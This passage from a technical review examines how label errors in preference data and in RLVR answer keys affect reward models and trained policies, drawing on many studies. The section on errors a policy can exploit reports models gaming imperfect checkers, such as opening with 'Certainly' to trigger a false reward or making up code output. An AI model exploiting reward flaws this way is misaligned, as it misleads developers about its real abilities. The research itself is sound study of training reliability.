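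Changing the learning algorithm could also change whether human or perfect labels gave better results. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues found that human labels beat perfect synthetic ones in the game Enduro. Their agent rarely passed another car by chance, but people rewarded it for getting close. With a different algorithm, Ibarz and colleagues reached about 1,400 points from 3,400 synthetic labels, where the earlier agent had scored zero with 5,500. Human labels no longer had an advantage in that game.

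The result could also depend on when the labellers worked. Christiano and colleagues attribute uneven progress on one robot task to a contractor who did not keep to the usual labelling schedule.

### What carries over to language models

Experiments in simulated control can prove that some things are possible, such as a ranking of labellers that reverses during training. They also let researchers count errors against a known reward, which is rarely possible with open-ended writing. But the stage at which the crowd fell behind and the error rate that an Atari agent tolerated are weak evidence about chatbots. A simulated walker flails at first, whereas a language model is fluent before anyone labels its responses, so the language model's first comparisons may be more like the walker's last ones, where the crowd did worse.

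People may also lack a settled preference for the label to record. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some answers reflect a stable preference, some a weak one and some none at all. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot responses twice, three days apart. They chose the same response 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, but only 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. A synthetic labeller doesn't have this inconsistency because its reward function is fixed.

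Language-model researchers also use simulated labellers, but these have no true reward to follow. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes one built from a large reward model trained on human feedback. The simulator converts the reward model's scores into a Bradley–Terry probability and samples its choice from that, so it imitates people's inconsistency as well as their preferences. Experiments with such a labeller can show how efficiently a method learns from a given pattern of choices. But any systematic error the reward model learned from people becomes part of the standard, and an experiment that uses the same simulator for training and evaluation cannot detect it.

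## Flipping preference labels on purpose

Researchers can also corrupt real preference data on purpose by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a chosen share of the pairs. They leave everything else unchanged and train on the result. If the score changes by more than the usual variation between runs, the flipped labels caused the change. In several such experiments, reward models lost little accuracy even with 30% of their labels flipped. However, most of the flips were random, while many human mistakes follow a pattern.

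### Why random flips are hard to see

Suppose that a share $q$ of careful labellers would prefer response A to response B, and that each label then flips with probability $p$. A label favours A if the labeller chose A and the label stayed as it was, or if the labeller chose B and the label flipped. The share of labels that favour A is therefore

$$q' = (1-p)q + p(1-q) = p + (1-2p)q.$$

If 80% of labellers prefer A to B, flipping 30% of the labels at random leaves 62% favouring A. In general, flipping a fraction $p$ of the labels multiplies A's lead over an even split by $1-2p$, which is positive when $p$ is below one half. A reward model with enough data will then still rank A above B.

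Training on flipped labels takes more data, because flipping shrinks the preferred response's lead, and a smaller lead is harder to tell from chance. Random variation in an average falls with the square root of the number of labels, so the number needed grows roughly as $1/(1-2p)^2$, where $p$ is the fraction of labels flipped. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives the same factor for DPO, under simplifying assumptions and with a loss that corrects for a known flip rate.

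| Labels flipped | Labels favouring A, if 80% did before | Labels needed, relative to clean data |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1 |
| 10% | 74% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 68% | 2.8 |
| 30% | 62% | 6.3 |
| 40% | 56% | 25 |
| 45% | 53% | 100 |

By this calculation, 60,000 pairs with 30% of labels flipped are worth about 9,600 clean pairs. Whether a buyer would notice depends on how many pairs the model needed. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Judy Hanwen Shen, Archit Sharma and Jun Qin found that a reward model could reach 95% of its full accuracy with 10% to 25% of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, but needed at least half of SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety. Poor labeling that would be noticeable in a small order can therefore go unnoticed in a large one.

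### Thirty percent flipped in four datasets

Shen and colleagues then flipped labels at random in four public datasets and trained reward models from four base models. The table gives the accuracy with 30% of labels flipped, as a percentage of the best accuracy for the same model and dataset:

| Dataset | Opt-350m | TinyLlama-1B | Llama2-7B | Llama2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
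| SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |

The researchers call the datasets "extremely noise invariant", but expressing results as a percentage of the best accuracy makes the lower ones look better than they are, since guessing already gives an accuracy of 50%. If the best accuracy was 65%, a reward model that had learned nothing would still keep 77% of it. A model that kept 78.9% would have an accuracy of 51%, so it would have lost more than nine-tenths of its gain over guessing. If the best accuracy was 75%, it would have lost a little under two-thirds of that gain. The higher results are more reassuring, since a model that kept 95.4% of a best accuracy of 65% would have an accuracy of 62% and keep about four-fifths of its gain.

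When trained on HH-RLHF with flipped labels, Llama2-7B kept 78.9% of its best accuracy, while Llama2-7B-chat, a model of the same size, kept 92.7%. Meta had already used part of HH-RLHF to train the chat model, which may have learned much of what the flipped labels obscured. A buyer could therefore judge the same damaged labels nearly harmless or not worth keeping, depending on which model they used to test them.

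Flipping labels did the most damage on HH-RLHF, which is odd because a model needs only a small part of that dataset, so it should have had labels to spare. Shen and colleagues suspect that it contained more errors to begin with, and existing errors make added flips more damaging. If 25% of labels are wrong at random and an experimenter flips 30% of them, some flips correct old mistakes, but the total error rate still rises to 40%. The number of labels needed rises from 4 times to 25 times the number needed with clean labels. If the dataset had started clean, the same flips would have raised that multiple from 1 to 6.3.

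### The same ranking with less confidence

Accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher score, so it doesn't reflect changes in the size of the gap. When A's share of the labels falls from 80% to 62%, the Bradley–Terry gap between the two scores falls from 1.39 to 0.49. The gap shrinks even more in clear cases. With 30% of labels flipped, a response that everyone prefers will win only 70% of the labels, so a reward model that fits them well should never score two responses more than 0.85 apart.

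Shen and colleagues observed this loss of confidence in reward models. As they flipped more labels, the models' predicted probabilities clustered around 0.5, but few rankings reversed, so accuracy held up until they had flipped 30% to 40% of the labels.

Calibration even improved. A model is well calibrated if the responses to which it gives a 70% chance of winning win about 70% of the time. The expected calibration error measures the average gap between predicted and actual win rates. For a reward model trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, the error fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% of them flipped. The original model was presumably overconfident, and the flipped labels made its predictions less extreme. A model that gave every response a 50% chance would be perfectly calibrated by this measure but useless for telling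 better responses from worse ones.

The smaller gaps matter when a developer uses the reward model to train a policy. Under the formula for the ideal policy, shrinking a gap from 1.39 to 0.49 has the same effect on that pair as making β, the setting that holds the policy near its starting point, 2.8 times larger. If the developer kept β fixed, the flipped labels would weaken the reward model's effect on the policy, but lowering β might recover much of the difference.

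### Random labels on a seven-point scale

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2, in which people compared responses on a scale from −3 to +3 that records both the direction and the strength of a preference. They replaced some of the labels with random draws from the seven levels. Three of the seven favour the other response, so replacing a quarter of the labels reverses only about 11% of all labels.

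| Labels replaced at random | Labels reversed (approximate) | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 43% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

With a quarter of the labels replaced, the score fell by about four points on one test but did not fall on RM-Bench, so a buyer who used only RM-Bench would have missed the damage.

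The steady decline in the RewardBench average suggests that the damage was real, but its size is uncertain because each condition has only one score. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, the model scored 0.619 with half of its labels random, 0.724 with three-quarters random and 0.668 with all random. A model cannot learn more about reasoning from purely random labels than from labels that are half sound, so something other than label quality must have moved these scores by several points.

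Afsharrad and colleagues also moved every label one level up or down, where the scale allowed, and the RewardBench score was 0.846. No label switched from favouring one response to favouring the other, because that takes two steps. They still counted 100% of the labels as corrupted, which shows that an error rate means little without a description of the errors.

### What flips do to the policy

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, studied how wrong labels affect the policy itself. They treated the preferences of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, so they knew the correct label for every pair. A much smaller language model wrote the responses, and they trained it with DPO on labels with error rates from 5% to 50%. They then measured how often the reward model preferred the trained model's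 responses to the starting model's. They did this for summaries and dialogue, with five to ten seeds per condition.

Up to an error rate of 30%, each additional 10 points of error lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The policy still beat the starting model more than half the time when 45% of the labels were wrong, but not when 50% were. Raising β did not help in general, and a higher rate of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, made the results worse.

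The number of labels needed follows a similar curve, rising slowly at first and then steeply as the error rate nears one half. A win rate is therefore a poor way to compare ordinary suppliers. It might barely distinguish a supplier whose labellers are wrong 10% of the time from one whose labellers are wrong 20% of the time, though it would reveal a supplier whose labels were close to random.

### Errors in the test labels

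Test labels contain errors too, and the flipping formula applies to them as well. If a share $e$ of the test labels is wrong at random, a reward model with a true accuracy of $a$ will score

$$e + (1-2e)a.$$

If a quarter of the test labels are wrong, a model that is 90% accurate scores 70%, and a perfect model scores 75%. A model that scores 65% on such a test is actually 80% accurate.

These errors also shrink the measured differences between models. Models with true accuracies of 90% and 80% would score 70% and 65%, so a buyer comparing two sets of labels would see half the real difference and need about four times as many test pairs to detect it reliably.

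Systematic errors can reverse the difference between two models' scores as well as compress it. If the same people supply the training and test labels and wrongly prefer the longer response in 15% of pairs, a reward model that copies the mistake will be marked correct on all of those pairs, while one that avoids it will lose 15 percentage points of accuracy.

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to clean the test labels for HH-RLHF. This can catch many labeling mistakes, but the test then measures agreement with GPT-4, which has its own biases.

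### How a model can do better than its labels

If labelling errors are random, a model can learn to be right more often than its labels. Random errors follow no consistent pattern, so a model trained on many labels averages out the errors and learns the correct pattern. It can still memorise individual errors if it trains on them for long enough.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the effect of flipped labels on an easy task, writing film reviews with a positive tone. They treated a sentiment classifier's ratings as the truth, kept only pairs in which it rated one review clearly more positive, and flipped 40% of the labels. They then trained GPT-2 Large on these pairs. With clean labels, DPO produced reviews with an average score of 0.99 out of 1. With the flipped labels, ordinary DPO scored 0.93 after 200 training steps, 0.72 after 400 and 0.88 after 1,000.

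They also tried a corrected loss. If $L$ is the usual DPO loss, they replaced it with

$$\frac{(1-p)\,L(\text{label as recorded}) - p\,L(\text{label reversed})}{1-2p},$$

which equals the loss on clean labels when averaged over the random flips. The average score returned to 0.99. A simpler correction, which treats each label as only probably right, scored 0.83. The flipped labels were the same in every case, so an observer who saw only the final scores might have concluded that they came from labellers of very different skill.

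Reward models' scores can also contradict the labels they were trained on. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and averaged the gaps between their scores for the two responses in each pair. On about a quarter of the training pairs, the average favoured the response that the labeller had rejected. The researchers then ranked the test pairs by how strongly the models' scores favoured the labeller's choice. GPT-4's choice matched the label on 95.6% of the 500 highest-ranked pairs, but on only 16.4% of the 500 lowest-ranked. The models' scores had apparently corrected many labelling mistakes, though the models may simply share some of GPT-4's preferences.

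In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, and GPT-4 outperformed that model. On language tasks, it came close to GPT-3.5 when the researchers added a loss term that reinforced its own confident answers. Training on ordinary text had already given GPT-4 most of the ability it needed, so the labels mainly had to indicate which task to do.

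A weak teacher's mistakes follow a pattern, however, and the student can learn the pattern too. When the task was to predict people's preferences between ChatGPT responses, the student usually closed only about a tenth of the gap between its teacher and a strong model trained on the true labels. The film reviews recovered completely from a 40% error rate because nothing about a review predicted whether its label had flipped. (Wrong reference answers in RLVR raise a similar problem, but there a program applies the mistake to everything the model writes.)

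### When mistakes cluster

People mislabel some pairs more often than others. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement than simple ones. Results from HH-RLHF fit this view. On pairs where the ten reward models of Wang and colleagues gave both responses almost the same score, GPT-4 agreed with the human label only 54.4% of the time, though GPT-4 may have been guessing too.

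It is hard to say how many of these disagreements are errors. Pan and colleagues used software to look for suspicious labels, and it flagged 1.4% of SafeRLHF, 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP, a collection of preferences from Reddit. If 48% of SHP's labels were random errors, even a perfect reward model would agree with only 52% of the labels, yet Gao, Alon and Metzler cite a reward model that agreed with about 74%. Many of the flagged labels must therefore be something other than random errors. Pan and colleagues work with responses one at a time, so a good response that lost to a better one may look mislabeled.

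Errors clustered on close pairs can do less harm than random flips. If labellers are evenly split on a pair, $q$ is 0.5 and the formula gives 0.5 for any value of $p$, so careless labelling of that pair changes nothing on average. Random flipping also changes labels on clear pairs, including those where one response is dangerous and the other is safe.

Gao, Alon and Metzler tested random flips and two kinds of error that were more common when the responses were close in quality. At the same error rate, all three did similar harm to the policies they trained. Discarding the close pairs helped against the two kinds of error concentrated there, but not against random flips. In all three cases, though, the correct label was still more likely than the wrong one for every pair, as long as the overall error rate was below 50%.

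Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, broke that condition. They wrote a rule that estimated a chance of error from features such as the length of the responses, and flipped every label for which the estimate was above 80%. Similar pairs therefore tended to flip together. The researchers used DPO to train Pythia-1B, a small language model, on two datasets. They tested whether it ranked clean pairs correctly and how often another AI model preferred its responses to those of the starting model:

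| Labels flipped | UltraFeedback: accuracy | UltraFeedback: win rate | HH_Golden: accuracy | HH_Golden: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68% | 67% | 99% | 87% |
| 10% | 62% | 60% | 94% | 34% |
| 20% | 59% | 56% | 84% | 30% |
| 30% | 55% | 65% | 73% | 21% |
| 40% | 52% | 64% | 59% | 27% |

On UltraFeedback, flipping 40% of the labels destroyed almost all of the model's ability to rank responses, but lowered its win rate by only about three points. On HH_Golden, whose preferred and rejected responses differ much more, flipping 10% left ranking accuracy at 94%, but the policy went from usually beating its starting model to usually losing to it. On each dataset, ranking accuracy and win rate would have led to opposite conclusions about the labels. Xu and colleagues do not compare these results with random flips at the same rates, so they do not show how much of the damage came from clustering.

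Clustering can matter even when the overall error rate is the same. Suppose two suppliers each get 16% of labels wrong. The first supplier's errors are random. The second supplier's labellers are wrong on 5% of the easy pairs, which make up four-fifths of the data, and on 60% of the hard ones. With enough data, a reward model trained on the first set can rank every pair correctly, while one trained on the second will get the hard pairs backwards and have a true accuracy of 80%. If each model is tested on labels from its own supplier, the first will score 84% and the second 88%.

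## Training on wrong answers that seemed to work almost as well as right ones

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the labels are reference answers, such as the solution to a maths problem, rather than preferences. The policy writes a group of responses to each question, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not. GRPO, the usual training algorithm, then gives each response an advantage,

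$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is the response's reward and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of 16 responses match, each match gets an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. When the reference answer is wrong, correct responses are among those that training discourages.

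In 2025, a model trained only on supposedly wrong reference answers improved almost as much as one trained on correct answers. This was partly because of abilities the model already had and partly because many of the "wrong" answers turned out to be right.

### Five rewards for a maths model

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with five different rewards. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a widely used test.

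| Reward | Responses that earned it | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Those that matched the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that matched the untrained model's most common answer in 64 tries | 27.1 |
| Wrong answers | Those that matched the most common answer, on problems where it was marked wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A random half | 21.4 |
| Format | Those with any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

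A buyer who judged the wrong answers by the 24-point gain would have approved them. That would have been a mistake, because the score rose by 21 points even with a random reward, which carries no information about any answer. The comparison between right and wrong answers is also slightly uneven, since the wrong-answer run used only problems that the model usually got wrong.

Training another model or using a newer test would have shown that the answers were bad. Both versions of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved significantly only when trained on correct answers. Meta's Llama models mostly stayed level or got worse when rewarded at random, for formatting or for wrong answers. On AIME 2025, a contest held after the models' training data cutoff, training on correct answers had a clear advantage even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The other rewards changed its score by −0.4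 to 4.5 points.

### What the base model could already do

Unusually, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code to work out the answer in 65% of its responses before RLVR, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. It got 61% of problems right when it wrote code and 28% when it did not. Training with the random, format and wrong-answer rewards raised the share of responses with code to about 90% or more. Shao and colleagues concluded that these rewards mainly brought out a skill the model had learned before RLVR began.

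They tested this idea without any training, by making each response begin with "Let's solve this using Python." Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, about half the gain it got from training on correct answers. The same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%, which makes sense if that model had never learned to reason well in code.

Code is only part of the explanation. When the researchers withheld rewards from responses that contained Python, the format reward stopped helping, but rewarding wrong answers helped as much as before on MATH-500. They suggest that many wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the program rewarded largely sound reasoning. A response also had to state its answer in a form the program could read before it could match the wrong answer, so rewarding wrong answers may have worked partly as a format reward.

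The gain from random rewards is harder to explain, because random advantages should cancel out. Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, which limits how far one update can change the model's probabilities and can favour behaviour that is already common. When they switched clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that the effect of clipping is too small to provide a useful signal, and that random rewards can also help models outside the Qwen family.

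The model may also have already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, cites an experiment that showed models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave the Qwen model stable gains.

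Some of the improvement may come from a low starting score. In an online critique of several such papers, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model with a better prompt. Shao and colleagues found that adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt could sometimes raise the untrained model's score. These explanations differ on the mechanism, but in each of them much of the gain comes from something other than the reference answers. In the abstract of their paper's 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect "genuine capability improvements", and they recommend testing training methods on several different models.

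### Many of the wrong answers were right

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 randomly chosen, supposedly wrong answers and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program had failed to recognise the correct answer written in a different form.

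They then checked the whole set. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each problem, and a program and GPT-5 compared these with the supposedly wrong answer. They instructed GPT-5 to accept 5.656854249492381 for $4\sqrt{2}$, for example. The check removed 16.4% of the set and left 12,769 problems. Zhu and Kang inspected 100 of the final judgements by hand and found no errors.

The two counts are hard to reconcile. If 16.4% of the set were correct, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct answers only about once in 100 draws. The sample may have been a fluke, or the full check may have missed some correct answers, in which case the experiment would understate the harm done by wrong ones.

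Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining wrong answers. It scored lower than the same model trained on clean data, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another set of contest problems. It also scored 1.2 to 5.6 points lower than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in the box. The content of the wrong answers therefore seems to have done slight harm, while practice in giving a readable answer helped.

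The trained model still beat the untrained one when each had a single try at a problem, but the untrained model solved more problems when each had several tries. Training on wrong answers had made the model more consistent but narrowed the range of problems it could solve. A buyer who measured only single-try accuracy would have seen an improvement.

The reward during training was an even more misleading guide to label quality. It was 149% higher with wrong answers than with clean data, because the wrong answers came from the model itself and were easy for it to reproduce.

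Removing the correct answers may not explain the whole change from the earlier result. The gap between right and wrong answers on MATH-500 was 5.0 points for Shao and colleagues and 9.0 for Zhu and Kang. But Shao and colleagues reported scores after 300 training steps, whereas Zhu and Kang trained for about 600, and the model trained on wrong answers did best at around step 200. The AIME figure is also less certain than it looks, because the two contests have 60 problems in total, so 10 points is only six problems.

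Smaller shares of wrong answers did less damage. When 10% of the answers were wrong, average accuracy fell by 1.5 points, which a buyer could easily mistake for chance. With 50% wrong, Zhu and Kang tried five alternatives to standard GRPO, including one that corrects for a known error rate. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO on clean data.

### Correcting 372 database queries

Zhu and Kang's second experiment used mistakes that people had made in ordinary labelling. The task was to translate questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. BIRD, a public dataset, pairs such questions with reference queries written by people. To write the right query, a labeller has to understand both the question and how the database stores its information.

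The researchers drew 600 examples at random from BIRD's training set. One researcher proposed corrections and another checked them, and they repeated this until the checker was satisfied. In the two cases where they could not agree, they brought in another author. They corrected 372 examples, or 62%.

They then trained five models on the original examples and on the corrected ones. The models were Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 685 billion parameters. A model earned a reward of 1 if its query returned the same result as the reference query, 0 if it did not and −1 if it failed to mark its answer properly. The training settings were the same for both versions. (The names of the data files suggest that the corrected set had 588 examples rather than 600, but a slightly smaller set should have been a disadvantage.)

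All five models did better with the corrected examples, by between 5.7 and 12.1 points. If the corrections had made no difference, all five would have done better by chance only 1 time in 32, and gaps this large would have been rarer still. An algorithm designed to compensate for wrong labels did not close the gap, even though Zhu and Kang gave it the 62% error rate.

This is strong evidence that downstream performance can detect bad labels. Each comparison used essentially the same base model, training settings and questions, so differences in these cannot explain the gap. The size of the gap still depended on the base model, since the same corrections improved one model twice as much as another.

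The test labels mattered too, because errors in them shrink the measured differences between models. Zhu and Kang used a version of BIRD's test in which Arcwise had corrected 161 of the 498 examples. If those examples had been left uncorrected and had been useless for telling the models apart, gaps of 5.7 to 12.1 points would have shrunk to about 4 to 8.

Few buyers will compare datasets that differ this much in quality. If the damage is proportional to the share of wrong labels, a dataset with an error rate 10 percentage points lower would raise the score by only one or two points, too little to detect reliably with a 498-question test. Zhu and Kang also knew before training that 62% of the examples were wrong, because they had checked them by hand, and they used the training runs to measure how much those errors lowered the score.

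### Why the same error rate can be harmless or ruinous

Other studies seemed to show that RLVR hardly needs accurate rewards. Gupta and Joshi reconcile most of the conflicting results by separating kinds of error. A false positive rewards an incorrect response, and a false negative withholds the reward from a correct one. A correct response therefore earns, on average, 1 minus the false-negative rate, while an incorrect response earns the false-positive rate. The difference is

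$$J = 1 - \text{false-positive rate} - \text{false-negative rate}.$$

$J$ is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that ignores correctness. Randomly flipping 40% of a perfect checker's rewards lowers $J$ to 0.2, by the same arithmetic as for flipped preferences.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what $J$ should do to training. If $p$ is the probability that the policy's response to a question is incorrect, their simplified model gives

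$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the reward. When $J$ is positive, errors become rarer and the model eventually reaches the same accuracy as with perfect rewards, only more slowly. When $J$ is 0 the model learns nothing, and when $J$ is negative it gets worse. Their experiments on programming tasks showed the same change of direction at $J = 0$.

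The formula also shows that even a perfect answer key can look useless if the problems are too hard for the base model. If the base model never solves a problem, $p$ is 1 and the right-hand side is 0. Every response earns the same reward, so training has nothing to reinforce and the model's score does not rise.

Even a large drop in $J$ can leave the score almost unchanged. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, randomly corrupted the results of unit tests, which check whether a program works. When both error rates were 5%, $J$ was 0.9 and the model's best score was 0.892. With 40% false negatives and 30% false positives, $J$ was only 0.3, but the best score was 0.895. It fell to 0.781 when $J$ was 0. Most of these results come from a single seed, so small differences mean little, but the score fell substantially only when the rewards were very poor.

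The base model can matter more than $J$. *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reversed the rewards for every response to a randomly chosen share of questions. With 40% of questions reversed, Qwen2.5-7B rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. With 30% reversed, Llama-3.1-8B fell to 0%, even though its rewards had a $J$ of 0.4, twice that of Qwen's, and the theory predicts only slower learning. Someone testing equally faulty rewards on these two models would have reached opposite conclusions about the rewards.

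Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to Qwen's stronger reasoning. They suggest that a response with a wrong answer often contains useful steps, which training can reinforce by mistake. To test this, they stopped checking answers and rewarded phrases such as "first, I need to". Qwen2.5-7B peaked at 70.2%, then began to reason at such length that it ran out of space to answer. The phrase reward would therefore look nearly as good as rewarding correct answers only if the model were judged by its peak score.

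Unlike a random flip, a wrong reference answer makes the checker reject every correct response, so the false-negative rate on that question is 1. If $m$ is the share of incorrect responses that match the wrong reference, then $J = 1 - m - 1 = -m$. The damage should therefore be greatest when the reference is a mistake the model often makes, as in Zhu and Kang's first experiment. Studies of random flips found that RLVR was robust because correct rewards still outnumbered false ones, but a model trained only on its own mistakes gets no correct rewards.

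The theory fits these results only loosely. Zhu and Kang also trained on random whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 as reference answers. Few responses would match such a number, so $J$ should have been close to 0 and the model should have stayed about the same. Instead it ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model. A possible reason is that GRPO magnifies rare rewards. If one response in 16 matches, its advantage is 3.9, more than twice the advantage each matching response gets when four match.

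Much of this evidence also comes from Qwen models. Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies that trained a policy, and 44 of them used a Qwen model. RLVR's apparent tolerance for errors may therefore be partly specific to Qwen.

### Errors that a policy can exploit

A policy can learn to exploit false positives that depend on how a response is written, but not random grading errors, because nothing in the response predicts them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always find the right answer. They added particular errors to a perfect checker. The two models they trained started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with correct rewards.

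Moderate random errors mostly slowed learning, as did false negatives that the model could avoid. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

False positives did more lasting harm. In one condition, the checker accepted any response that contained the word "Certainly". The model learned to open with that word while still doing mostly sound arithmetic. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy stopped at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for clean training. Because accuracy had risen from about 20%, the training would look like a success without the clean run for comparison.

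In another condition, the trigger was "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model wrote code and then made up the output, so the reward reinforced a method that gave wrong answers. But when Shao and colleagues rewarded the word "python" without checking the answer, Qwen2.5-Math improved, because it was good at predicting what code would print. Whether this false reward helps or harms depends on what the base model does when it writes code.

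Measuring $J$ before training cannot reveal this danger. Suppose a checker is perfect except that it accepts any response containing a certain trigger, which appears in 2% of incorrect responses. The false-positive rate is then 0.02 and $J$ is 0.98. Each time the trigger earns a reward, training makes it more common. Once it appears in every response, the false-positive rate is 1 and $J$ is 0, so correct answers no longer have an advantage. With random errors, the rates stay the same throughout training.

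Labels with a lower error rate can even do more damage. Egashira and colleagues first had the checker accept answers within a certain distance of the correct one, on either side. When they allowed errors on only one side, the checker accepted fewer wrong answers but the models did worse, probably because they learned to guess consistently too high or too low. Human answer keys could contain similar one-sided errors if, for example, the people who wrote them always rounded down.

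Mixing in some correct labels can limit the harm. When Egashira and colleagues used the perfect checker on one training step in ten, models that would have stopped improving mostly recovered, though more slowly than with clean rewards. In the case that led to collapse, the researchers had to use it on every second step.

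## Reward models of unequal accuracy that train similar policies

Wrong reference answers affect the policy directly, but preference labels usually affect it through a reward model, which a developer can test first. A more accurate reward model does not always train a better policy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports nine reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on a test of accuracy, yet the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7.

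### Seventeen reward models and one starting policy

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must score one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing would earn about 25 points out of 100.

Malik and colleagues trained a separate policy with each of 17 reward models, starting each time from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that had learned only by imitating example answers. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and averaged each policy's scores on nine tasks. The starting policy averaged 54.1.

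They also tried each reward model in best-of-N selection, which leaves the policy unchanged. The starting policy generates N responses to a prompt (here 16), and the reward model picks the one it scores highest.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Policy after PPO | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the policy | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 |
| Matched, but trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 38.0 to 56.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 |
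| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.5 to 56.4 | 54.7 to 56.4 |
| Trained on different prompts from the policy's | 2 | 65.8 to 67.1 | 57.0 to 58.5 | 49.2 to 50.0 |

(The last two columns use different sets of tasks, so their scores are not comparable with each other.)

Among the nine matched reward models, the one with the second-lowest benchmark score, 55.5, produced the best policy. The small differences between the policies may be mostly due to chance. Two of the nine reward models had the same starting model, labels, learning rate and number of passes through the data, yet their policies scored 59.5 and 60.3. That gap is two-thirds of the range across all nine policies. Malik and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint from several training settings for each reward model, which tends to shrink the differences between policies.

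The policies may have reached the highest score this model can get on these tasks with this kind of data, which would be about 60. Another version of the Tulu model, trained with DPO on much of the same preference data, scored 60.3.

The flipped labels show that very bad reward models do affect the policy's score. The reward model that scored 22.1, slightly worse than guessing, left the policy at its starting score of 54.2. The one that scored 6.1 had learned to prefer wrong answers, and its policy fell to 38.0.

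### Why best-of-N gives a different answer

Across 113 reward models, the correlation between the RewardBench 2 score and the average best-of-16 score was 0.87. Among the nine matched models, it was about 0.7, but the correlation between the RewardBench 2 score and the PPO score was slightly negative. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model that ranks every response correctly always picks the best response available. PPO also depends on how far apart the scores are and how the policy changes during training.

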